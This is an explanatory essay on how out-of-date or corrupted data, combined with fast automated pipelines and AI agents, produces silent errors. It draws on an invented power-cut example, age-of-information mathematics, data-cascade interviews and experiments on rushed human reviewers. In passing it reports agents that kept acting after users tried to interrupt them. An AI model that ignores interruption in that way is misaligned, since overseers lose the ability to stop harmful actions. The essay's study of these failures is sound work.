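# How fast automated decisions turn out-of-date data into serious AI errors

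## Stale data, decision speed and the time to catch an error

Banks, hospitals, electricity companies and armies use software to make or prepare decisions that people once made. The software relies on records such as database entries, sensor readings, documents and maps, which were produced earlier and often for another purpose. When a record no longer matches the world, a decision based on it can be wrong even if the software ran as intended. The harm depends partly on whether someone notices the mismatch before the decision takes effect, and a faster process leaves less time to notice it.

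In an invented example, a city surveyor walks past a brick building in March 2019, sees pallets and forklifts, and enters "warehouse" in the land register. In 2022 the owner lets the building to a vaccination clinic, but nobody updates the register. The local electricity company copies the register every night, and a model uses the copy to score how much damage a power cut would do at each building. In March 2026 the grid runs short of power. The model gives the building a low score, a program puts it on the disconnection list, and a remote switch cuts its power. Four hours later, the clinic's refrigerators are warm and its vaccines are unusable.

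For the electricity company, the register is *upstream data*, meaning the records, feeds, documents and features (input values computed from other data) that a model or agent receives from other systems. Errors in it are hard to fix because the control room sees the damage, while the surveyor's office, which could correct the entry, never does. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes the same pattern in commercial data systems, where the visible symptom usually appears several steps away from its cause.

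The entry "warehouse" is a *stale record*. It was correct when the surveyor made it but became false because the world changed. A *corrupted input* is wrong because somebody or something damaged, mislabelled or altered it, by accident or on purpose. If the surveyor had seen a clinic and typed the code for a warehouse, the register would contain the same word and the company would cut the same power, but the remedy would differ. More frequent surveys fix stale records but do little about a form that makes typing errors likely.

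### How a record copied this morning can be seven years old

At two o'clock on the afternoon of the power cut, the company's copy of the record is eleven hours old, but the surveyor's observation is seven years old. *Data age* means the time since a fact was last observed to be true, whatever has happened to its record since, so the data age here is seven years.

Network engineers have a formal version. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, survey a field that began with sensors and vehicles sending status updates to a distant monitor. Each update carries a timestamp, the moment at which the source generated it. If u(t) is the timestamp of the freshest update that the monitor has received by time t, then the age of the monitor's information is

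Δ(t) = t − u(t).

Δ follows a sawtooth pattern over time. It rises by one second per second until a newer update arrives, then drops to the time that update spent in transit. If survey results take three months to reach the register, even a brand-new entry is already three months old.

The formula gives the right answer only if u is the time of the observation. Suppose an engineer at the electricity company instead uses the time of the nightly copy, which is the easiest timestamp to find. The plotted age then falls to zero at 3 a.m. every night and never exceeds a day, while the true age of the clinic's record keeps rising from March 2019. A dashboard built on copy times would show the data as fresh on the afternoon of the power cut.

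A temporal database can store the period when a fact is true ("valid time") separately from when the database recorded it ("transaction time"). That helps, but it doesn't solve the clinic's problem, because the old entry's valid time has no end date until somebody reports that the warehouse closed in 2022.

A third clock could start only when the record becomes outdated. Yates and colleagues mention work that uses this measure for web caches, which keep local copies of web pages. By that measure, the clinic's record is about four years old. This would be the most useful figure, but the electricity company can't compute it without learning of the change it missed. It can use the time since observation as a substitute.

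Age is an imperfect substitute for error, since an old record can still be right. If the surveyor also visited the building next door that day in 2019, and it is still a warehouse, its record is just as old but correct. How quickly the risk of error grows with age depends on the fact recorded. Yates and colleagues represent this with a penalty function p(Δ), which never falls as the age Δ rises but may curve or jump. The recorded position of a moving car is useless after seconds, whereas the use of a building usually stays the same for years and then changes in a day. Averages over a whole database hide such differences. *Information Latency* (2026), which applies the idea of information age to economics, concludes that neither average delay nor average update frequency fully describes how good an information system is. For example, a register with thousands of new entries a day can still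 contain one that nobody has checked since 2019.

### Slack, detection time and agents

Whether the wrong entry does damage depends on two more quantities. One is *slack*, the time between proposing a decision and its effect becoming irreversible. In the example, the program proposes the disconnection at 14:00, the switch opens at 14:10 and the vaccines spoil at 18:10, so the slack is four hours and ten minutes. Four hours of that come from the refrigerators and only ten minutes from the company's procedure. If the building had housed people on ventilators with short-lived batteries, those ten minutes would have been much of the slack.

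*Detection time* runs from the first wrong decision until someone or something notices and stops the process. If a nurse rings the control room and an engineer restores the power at 15:30, detection takes an hour and a half and the vaccines survive. If the cut falls on a Sunday and the staff find warm refrigerators on Monday morning, it takes most of a day. Whoever notices the error must also be able to stop the process. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents between people and AI agents, includes cases in which users tried to interrupt an agent and it carried on.

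An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, counts a system as an agent only if it can break a high-level objective into smaller goals, plan for them over time, and use tools to change its surroundings directly, beyond conversing with a user. In an example from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a language model can provide information about investment strategies, while an agent can execute the trades.

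In the electricity company, a model that only scores would give the building a low number and leave the rest to others. A recommending system would draft the disconnection list for an engineer to approve. An agent would draft the list and open the switches. All three would start from the same wrong entry. With the first two, the engineer's reading time adds to the time available to catch the error, and an engineer who lives near the harbour might recognise the address. With the agent, that reading time disappears unless the designers deliberately add a pause. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* notes that an agent works through a sequence of operations, so there could be a chance to step in between them. In the incidents it covers, however, that chance had gone before anyone could use it, and some of those agents had completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react.

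### Three kinds of failure

When an automated decision goes wrong, people tend to blame "the AI". That covers at least three different events.

The model may reason badly from good data. For example, a register may correctly list a clinic, but the model ranks it below a car park. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which a language model querying a database writes a query that runs without an error message but groups the figures by the wrong key.

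The model may instead reason well from bad data. The register lists a warehouse, and the model correctly concludes that an empty-looking warehouse can do without power for an afternoon. Retraining the model would not help, because any competent model or person would draw the same conclusion from the same entry.

A person or a rule may also let a known problem through. Suppose a meter reader reported the clinic in 2023 and the report sat in a queue, or company policy required a fresh survey every five years and managers waived it each spring because nothing had ever gone wrong. Sociologists call repeated waivers like these the *normalization of deviance*, a concept developed in a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the concept to the AI industry and describes how a practice that violates a safety norm comes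 to seem normal when it is repeated without disaster.

The distinction matters because each failure needs a different repair, and the symptom alone doesn't show which. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) makes this point about language models. A wrong answer may come from an out-of-date index of the documents the model searches, an unannounced update by the model's supplier, or the model making something up, and all three reach the user as "the LLM produced wrong output". One accident can also combine several kinds of failure. The clinic loses power because of bad data, and the data is still bad in 2026 because the surveys were waived.

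Errors that come from good reasoning on bad data are especially hard to spot, because they often raise no error message. Software reports an error when it can't complete an operation or when a value breaks a written rule. Neither happens with the clinic, because "warehouse" is a permitted value, the nightly copy finishes, the score falls in the usual range, and the switch opens on command. The wrongly grouped query raises no error either, but an analyst can find the mistake by comparing the query with the original request. Reading through the model's work on the clinic doesn't reveal the mistake, since each step follows correctly from the one before. The register doesn't match what is on the street, and only a second source of information about the street can expose the mismatch.

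Bajaj defines this formally. A system is "blind" to a failure when every measurement its operators have installed returns a value it could also have returned if the system were healthy. The blindness is *structural* if no signal available to the operators could reveal the failure, and *incidental* if some available signal could but nobody has set up the measurement. If the electricity company knows nothing about the building except its entry in the register, its blindness is structural. If its billing department has been invoicing a clinic there since 2022, the blindness is incidental, and the company could end it by comparing two tables.

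Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53 per cent were silent, meaning that they came to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. That share deserves some caution because the sample is small, one independent researcher assembled it, and some types of failure count as silent by definition. The incidents also had many causes besides stale data.

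*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents in full 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant agent. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70 per cent of the failures. In one incident, a logging fault saved a web server's error page in place of the day's source material. The language model downstream turned the error text into a confident industry analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu counts four such fabrications and concludes that in all four the model behaved as its training would predict, given the corrupted material it received. The study shows that corrupted input can produce fluent, normal-looking prose, but it can't show how common silent failures are,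 because Wu runs the system and chose only silent incidents.

### Speed as cause or as bystander

If software doesn't flag bad data, a person has to notice it, which takes time. Faster pipelines remove the pauses in which people used to catch bad inputs, hence the claim that speed itself causes harm. Many of those pauses existed for other reasons. A disconnection list waited overnight on a desk, or an engineer had to telephone the district office before cutting anyone off, and occasionally someone noticed that the list included a clinic. An organisation that automates the list and drops the telephone call may not realise that it has removed a check, because no document described the call as one.

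In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, the international law scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) discuss the US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. They argue that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations at greater speed and scale and reduced the opportunities to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence. "Friction is not inefficiency," they write, because it gives people room to doubt and check.

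A rival view is that the data, or the organisation that failed to maintain it, is at fault and that speed is incidental. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued this about the same strike, relying largely on former military officials and unnamed sources. According to the article, people missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and a closer look at the images or an ordinary internet search might have prevented the deaths. Automation could then help prevent such errors, because software can search more sources in a minute than a reviewer can in a day. The invented clinic gives this view some support, because its entry was wrong for four years and there was enough time to correct it.

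Experimental evidence also gives reason to doubt that a pause helps by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer who has ten spare minutes but sees only the word "warehouse" will probably approve the power cut. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to check a source other than the record.

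The two claims are compatible in any single accident, since fresh data or a longer pause might each have prevented it, but they imply different results across many decisions. If speed matters in its own right, an organisation that shortens its reviews while keeping the same records should see a larger share of its errors get through, and restoring the pause should lower that share. If speed is incidental, changing the length of the review should barely affect the share, and only better records should reduce it. A rise in the total number of errors can't show which claim is right, because a system that makes more decisions from the same faulty records will make more mistakes even if its reviewers are just as careful.

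## How data goes out of date or gets corrupted upstream

The clinic lost its power in 2026 because of a change that nobody reported in 2022. People who build AI systems for hospitals, farms and roads describe similar delays between a fault in the data and the harm it causes. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern a *data cascade*, meaning a chain of harmful effects that starts with a data problem and becomes visible only later, downstream.

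### The 2021 interviews

Between May and July 2020, the six researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, insurance claims and landslide mapping. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 on the US and 14 on East and West African countries, mostly Nigeria. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project.

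The researchers sorted the cascades by cause. One person could report several, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A messy or changing physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the field of use | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
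| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The regional differences are based on very few people (12.5 per cent of the US group is two interviewees), so I'd put little weight on them.

The most common cause was change in the physical world. In India, a system for spotting traffic violations failed when the weather moved a camera slightly. In the US, a model that detected landslides by comparing images from before and after misclassified new houses and roads as landslides.

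A wildlife team in India lacked knowledge of the field it was working in. Patrollers told the team that its model was predicting the wrong locations for poaching, and most of the poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. If the patrollers had followed the model, they would have concentrated on some areas and left others unprotected.

Data quality can suffer when the people who collect the data gain nothing from doing it well. A community health worker in India had stopped making an effort, telling a startup founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the work. Some field workers even made up data.

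A US medical robotics team lost four months of recordings because of poor documentation. Collaborators had changed the layout of the data without understanding how the team used it. Thorough field notes, by contrast, helped the staff of a fish-farming project save a large part of their dataset. The notes even recorded the time of a lunch break, which later helped the staff diagnose a fault.

These problems surfaced late partly because of how developers test models. A team usually holds back some of its dataset and checks the model's predictions against it. If most poaching attacks are missing from the dataset, they are missing from the held-back part too, so the model can still score well. Measures such as accuracy also describe the whole system, so a falling score doesn't identify the faulty data. Cascades that began in the physical world took longest to appear, up to two or three years,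 and almost always appeared after the system was in use. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a summary for general readers, traces many cascades to the stage when a team defines and collects its data.

The 92 per cent is the share of interviewees who recalled a cascade, so it doesn't measure how many AI projects have one. The researchers found people through professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, then asked them directly about data quality, which may have favoured people with problems to report. Pandemic travel limits also prevented the researchers from watching anyone at work. They concluded that most cascades were avoidable, but they had no comparison group of projects that had taken more care. I think the study is most useful as a list of the ways cascades happen.

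The study also dates from 2020, when interviewees mostly got their data from sensors, nurses and patrollers. Later interviews suggest that the problem persists. All fifteen industry workers interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) raised problems with the accuracy or reliability of data. They most often mentioned wrong outputs caused by poor or misunderstood data, and their organisations still frequently put model development first. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) also covers large general-purpose models and agents, whose upstream data may include synthetic data, labels produced by a model, one model's judgement of another's output, and the context from which an agent works. A cascade can therefore now begin with a machine's mistake, as it did when Wu's assistant turned a web server's error page into a news analysis. Both studies are again based on interviews,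 so they can't show whether cascades have become more or less common.

### What broke in a Google pipeline

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, used outage records to examine failures in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that reads data, trains models and puts them to use. They concluded that most of the outages did not centre on machine learning, and that more of them had to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, in which many computers share the work.

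Huyen's course notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) put the count at 96 outages, 60 of which (62.5 per cent) had causes not directly related to machine learning. In the talk *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021), McGlohon, another Google engineer, divides the failures in the same review differently, with 30 per cent "inherent to ML" and 40 per cent "inherent to distributed systems". Huyen's figures leave 37.5 per cent for machine learning, so the two accounts don't quite match, perhaps because Huyen and McGlohon classified some failures differently. In both accounts, well over half of the failures began outside the model.

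Those 60 outages can't all be attributed to bad data. Huyen mentions errors in joining data from several sources, but also scheduler errors. McGlohon's examples are faulty software releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems. The review supports the narrower advice to look beyond the model when something goes wrong.

Outage records may also miss the failures that matter most here. An outage is recorded because someone noticed it, but a register can return a false entry for years without anyone noticing. Underwood's talk *ML Outage Fable* (2021) warns that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents first come to light in public. Stale or corrupted data could account for a larger or smaller share of all harmful failures than of recorded outages.

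### How good records go bad

**A feed stops updating.** Suppose a substation reports a load of 40 megawatts at 13:00 and then its data link fails. At 14:00 the control program still reads 40, which is a plausible load. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) lists stalled pipelines among the faults that often lower quality once a model is stable. According to McGlohon, if nobody has built safeguards, such a fault either stops new models from reaching users or lets bad ones through, and the predictions get worse until people lose trust in them.

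Engineers also knowingly accept slightly out-of-date data when they use caches. A cache usually gives its local copy of the data an expiry time, after which the program fetches a new copy. If the expiry time is ten minutes, the copy can be wrong for nearly ten minutes. Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* that expiry times can't practically keep data as fresh as real-time applications need.

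**A correction goes into an unconnected system.** The electricity company's meter reader reports the clinic, and a clerk updates the billing records. If billing identifies buildings by meter number and the land register by plot, the correction won't reach the register until someone links the two. The company then has both a correct and an incorrect record of the building, and its disconnection program reads the incorrect one. (Unconnected databases also figure in the Minab school strike.) McGlohon advises teams to make sure that the owners of data know where and when others need it. A surveyor's office that doesn't know about the disconnection program has no reason to warn anyone about an old entry.

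**A unit or field changes its meaning.** Sambasivan and colleagues report that field partners on a US wildlife project forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes, and the developer called the data useless. Each position was still correct, but a program that assumed five minutes between positions would have calculated that an animal walking in a straight line was moving at twelve times its true speed.

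The meaning of a field can also shift without anyone changing a setting. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, a column on computing research, gives the example of a model that uses the number of clicks an item has received. If in training the program fetches that number a day after the item is published, but in live use it does so after an hour, the field holds two different quantities. Both would pass an automatic test for missing columns or impossible values.

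**A default value replaces a missing one.** Someone leaves "people on site" blank on a form, and the import program enters 0. The system then can't distinguish a building with an unknown number of people from an empty one, so it gives the building a low score. Huyen lists missing values filled in incorrectly among the internal faults that teams mistake for changes in the outside world.

Sometimes a gap in the data is the most important information. A researcher told Sambasivan and colleagues about an acquaintance's system for tracking older people's medication, which stopped receiving data from one user, who had died. The researcher worried that in mental health care, too, missing data could be a sign that someone's condition was getting worse. A program that filled the gap with the user's usual values would hide that sign.

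Records go out of date when a feed stops updating or a correction isn't passed on, so a record's age gives some warning of these problems. A changed unit, a wrong default or deliberate tampering corrupts a record on the day it arrives, so its age won't reveal the error.

### The chance that an old record is false

For stale records, the warning can take the form of a number. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change at a constant average rate λ, and that someone last verified a record a time τ ago. Divide τ into n short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about λτ/n, so the chance that the fact survives them all is (1 − λτ/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λτ). The chance that the record is now false is therefore

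P(false) = 1 − e^(−λτ).

If, for illustration, buildings change their use at a rate of 2 per cent a year, then for a record last verified seven years ago, λτ = 0.02 × 7 = 0.14, and the chance that it is false is 1 − e^(−0.14), or about 13 per cent. Multiplying 2 per cent by seven gives 14 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts a building that changes use twice as two false records.

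The answer depends heavily on λ. Only about 3 per cent of seven-year-old records would be false if λ were 0.5 per cent a year, but half would be if it were 10 per cent. The electricity company can estimate λ by checking a random sample of buildings in person. If 13 out of 100 seven-year-old records are wrong, then λ = −ln(0.87)/7, which is about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, if the company will accept less than a 1 per cent chance that a record is false, it would have to verify each building about every six months.

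An average rate doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 buildings change at 1 per cent a year, and the other 100, in a harbour district under redevelopment, change at 11 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent. After seven years, about 61 of the stable buildings and 54 of the harbour buildings have false records. A surveyor who visited only the harbour could remove almost half of the errors by checking a tenth of the register.

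The formula also assumes that the record was right to begin with. If surveyors mistype 3 per cent of entries, a new record has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance for a seven-year-old record rises from 13 to about 16 per cent. The formula further assumes that a fact never changes back, but a warehouse that became a clinic might later become a warehouse again. Not all 130 false records would lead to harmful decisions. A clinic wrongly listed as a warehouse may lose its power, but the reverse error only keeps the power on in a warehouse.

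Computer scientists use this model of random changes for copied data, and it describes changes to web pages well. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000) studied how best to refresh a local copy of a source that someone else controls. They tested their analysis on more than four months of data from 270 websites, and their new refresh policy kept the copies considerably fresher than existing policies did. Better copying wouldn't have saved the clinic, because the land register itself was wrong.

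### Why sending updates faster can make data older

Updating data more often keeps it fresher up to a point, after which it makes the staleness worse. The *age of information*, the sawtooth quantity Δ(t) from the previous section, shows why.

Take a substation that sends load readings to a control room over a link that needs one second, on average, to deliver each reading. The average age of the control room's information is the area under the sawtooth divided by the time elapsed. Yates and colleagues divide that area update by update. A reading that enters the link Y seconds after the previous one, and takes T seconds to get through, adds YT + Y²/2 to the area. With E standing for the average over many readings, the average age is

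Δ = (E[YT] + E[Y²]/2) / E[Y].

E[YT] is the hard term to calculate because Y and T are related. After a long gap, the queue has had time to empty, so the next reading tends to get through quickly.

Kaul, Yates and Gruteser solved the problem in 2012 for a very simple queue. Readings enter it at random moments, delivery times vary at random, and a single link delivers every reading in the order in which it arrived. If the link can deliver μ readings per second, and ρ is the rate of sending divided by μ, the average age is

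Δ = (1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

The first term is the time that delivery takes. The second comes from the gaps between readings and shrinks as the substation sends more. The third comes from waiting in the queue, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. With μ at one reading per second, the terms in seconds are:

| Load on the link (ρ) | Delivery | Gaps between readings | Queue | Average age |
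|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 10.2 |

Raising the link's load from 50 to 90 per cent sends 80 per cent more readings but makes the control room's information almost three times as old, because most of the extra readings wait behind others that are already out of date. The average age is lowest, at just under 3.5 seconds, when the load is about 53 per cent and the link is idle nearly half the time.

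The exact figures hold only for this queue, and other designs do better. Yates and colleagues also cover systems that deliver the newest update first and discard the older ones it replaces. This works for a single substation, where only the latest load matters, but it would work badly for a land register, where a new report about a warehouse doesn't replace a waiting report about a clinic.

The formula's terms also help show which remedy fits which system. The clinic's record was old almost entirely because of the gap between surveys, so an extra survey in 2023 would have helped, but faster delivery would not. For a congested stream of sensor readings, the remedy is instead to send fewer readings or use a faster link.

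*Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) analyses how old data is when a system makes decisions, for a queue that handles updates in order of arrival. The average age depends on how fast updates arrive and how fast the system processes them, but not on how often the system decides. Under that model, an electricity company that redraws its disconnection list every minute instead of every hour makes sixty times as many decisions, but the data behind them is, on average, just as old.

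## Why faster decisions let more bad data through

When the electricity company draws up its disconnection list more often, more errors get through for three reasons. The company makes more wrong decisions before anyone notices, it has less time to catch each one, and it can use a single bad record in many decisions at once. These effects can differ greatly in size, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

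### The arithmetic of speed

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Bad inputs make two per cent of a company's decisions wrong. A slow version of its process makes 10 decisions a day and waits 24 hours before carrying each one out. A fast version makes 1,000 a day and waits six minutes.

Volume is the simplest effect. If a process makes r decisions a day, a share q of them is wrong, and the detection time is D days, then the process makes about

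r × q × D

wrong decisions before anyone stops it. With a detection time of half a day, that comes to 0.1 for the slow process and 10 for the fast one.

But detection time may also depend on speed. Suppose the company learns of its errors only from complaints, and one wrong decision in 20 leads to a complaint. Either process makes about 20 wrong decisions, on average, before the first complaint. The slow process takes 100 days to make them and the fast one takes a day, so speed affects when the company discovers the errors more than how many people they harm. With any delay in responding, though, the fast process again makes more wrong decisions than the slow one. If a complaint takes a day to reach someone who can stop the process, the fast process makes another 20 wrong decisions in that day, and the slow one makes an average of 0.2.

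When a decision takes effect sooner, people have less time to catch an error in it. If they discover a wrong decision after 12 hours on average, with the same chance of discovery in every hour, a wait of w hours lets them catch a share 1 − e^(−w/12) of the errors. That is about 86 per cent for a 24-hour wait and less than 1 per cent for a six-minute wait.

| | Slow process | Fast process |
|---|---|---|
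| Decisions a day (assumed) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share with bad inputs (assumed) | 2% | 2% |
| Average time to discover an error (assumed) | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Wait before the decision takes effect (assumed) | 24 hours | 6 minutes |
| Wrong decisions a day | 0.2 | 20 |
| Share caught in time | 86% | 0.8% |
| Uncaught errors a day | 0.03 | 20 |

The fast process lets through about 730 times as many errors as the slow one. It makes 100 times as many decisions, and lost slack makes each decision about 7 times as likely to contain an uncaught error, raising the chance from about 0.3 to 2 per cent.

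The figure of 7 depends heavily on how long errors take to discover. If the average were 4 hours, a day's wait would catch almost every error, and cutting the wait to six minutes would multiply the uncaught share by nearly 400. If the average were 12 days, a day's wait would catch only 8 per cent of errors, and the same cut would raise the uncaught share by less than a tenth. The clinic's entry in the land register stayed wrong for four years, so one more day would probably have made no difference.

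When many decisions rely on the same record, an error in it can make them all wrong at once. So far, the fast company's 20 wrong decisions a day have come from scattered records. Suppose instead that all 1,000 daily decisions use one table, such as a list of how long each type of building can run on batteries, and that the table is wrong on 2 per cent of days. The company still averages 20 wrong decisions a day, but now, on average, it makes 1,000 on one day in every 50 and none on the other 49. A manager who checks a week of decisions will probably find nothing wrong.

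*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, uses "contamination" for a wrong state that an agent keeps and reuses, and "cascade" for one error that influences several later events. A single correction to a shared error repairs every later decision, but not the decisions already carried out, and a faster process will have carried out more of them.

### Reviewers with less time

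Many organisations rely on a person to catch errors before a decision takes effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. Faster decisions make this checking harder because reviewers' hours don't grow with the number of decisions.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. If each review takes 20 minutes, an engineer with seven hours a day for reviews can check ten decisions in three hours and twenty minutes. A thousand decisions a day would require 48 such engineers, or one engineer spending 25 seconds on each.

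*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners that offers some evidence of what happens when L shrinks. After promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar decline among people who oversee agents. Repeated requests for approval wear down their attention until they approve by reflex, and the decline can begin long before any failure makes it visible.

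*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work. When participants used an existing detailed log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display reduced the time they spent finding errors. The studies also found that focusing on the steps could give people a reason to rely on the agent too much.

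Several experiments have measured how a time limit affects people who receive faulty AI advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people puzzles adapted from a standard reasoning test and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 228 people to a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 to no time limit.

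| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed right advice after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but it didn't make them more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed it about three-quarters of the time even with no limit at all. (The researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.)

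*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly similar result for specialists. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted how often a wrong AI estimate turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one, using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7 per cent) with the countdown and in the same number without it.

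The countdown seemed to make those errors larger. The experts' estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average is based on only 19 widely scattered cases, so the difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

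Earlier experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that it increased overreliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two other experiments with seemingly conflicting results. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and extra time helped them move away from wrong predictions. In the other, they made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and extra time made them more likely to accept it. A plausible explanation is that hurried people stick with whatever came first. If so, the order of information matters for reviewers, who usually see the system's proposal first.

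*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that longer deliberation was associated with rejecting wrong AI advice more often, but also with rejecting correct advice more often. Participants chose how long to think, so the study can't show that the extra time caused either increase.

People at work are more often hurried by a queue than by a countdown. In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers who arrived at random during five-minute rounds. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* *Algorithm Reliance* reports that heavier workloads made participants more willing to use an algorithm's advice, and that those with the worse of two algorithms made slightly poorer recommendations than those with none. A bad joke does little harm, but as in a busy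 control room, work kept arriving while participants were deciding.

When advice arrives may matter as well as how long people have to answer. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people identified targets from a virtual drone with help from an AI assistant. When the assistant misled them, they were right 50.2 per cent of the time if it was fast and 61.1 per cent if it was slow. The slow assistant was also more accurate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of speed.

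Baker and colleagues also combined the individual answers into simulated teams. With the slow assistant, teams of eight recovered to 100 per cent accuracy despite the misleading advice. With the fast assistant, accuracy levelled off at about 74 per cent because members who had followed the same misleading advice made the same mistakes. An organisation that adds reviewers but shows them all the same bad record can expect a similar limit.

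People often accept wrong advice even when they are not rushed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Training may help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less likely to over-trust an algorithm's advice than a comparable sample of the public.

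These experiments probably overstate how well reviewers would catch stale data. The participants had the puzzle or the image in front of them, so they could have found the error by looking harder, which an engineer who sees only the word "warehouse" can't do. The advice was also wrong often, which gives people reason to stay alert. It was wrong in about half of the cases in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, compared with 2 per cent in the worked example. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

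In a further experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave found that a small payment for each correct answer, together with immediate feedback, raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. The experiment didn't test the payment and the feedback separately. Immediate feedback is also hard to provide where it matters most, because somebody has to know the right answer already.

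### Tight coupling and the AWS outage

A shortage of slack does more damage when many steps depend on one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used the term *tight coupling* for systems in which each step triggers the next so quickly, and in such a fixed order, that people have little chance to pause the process or work around a fault. A loosely coupled system has time between steps, spare supplies and other ways to do the job. The electricity company's process becomes tightly coupled when a program sends the disconnection list straight to the switches instead of the list lying on a desk overnight. Perrow argued that serious accidents become hard to avoid in systems that combine tight coupling with interactions the designers didn't foresee.

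An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other organisations, shows both. It began in the company's Northern Virginia region on 19 October 2025. A timing fault in ordinary automation, not an AI model, caused it.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one in force. It then updates the addresses one after another, usually quickly.

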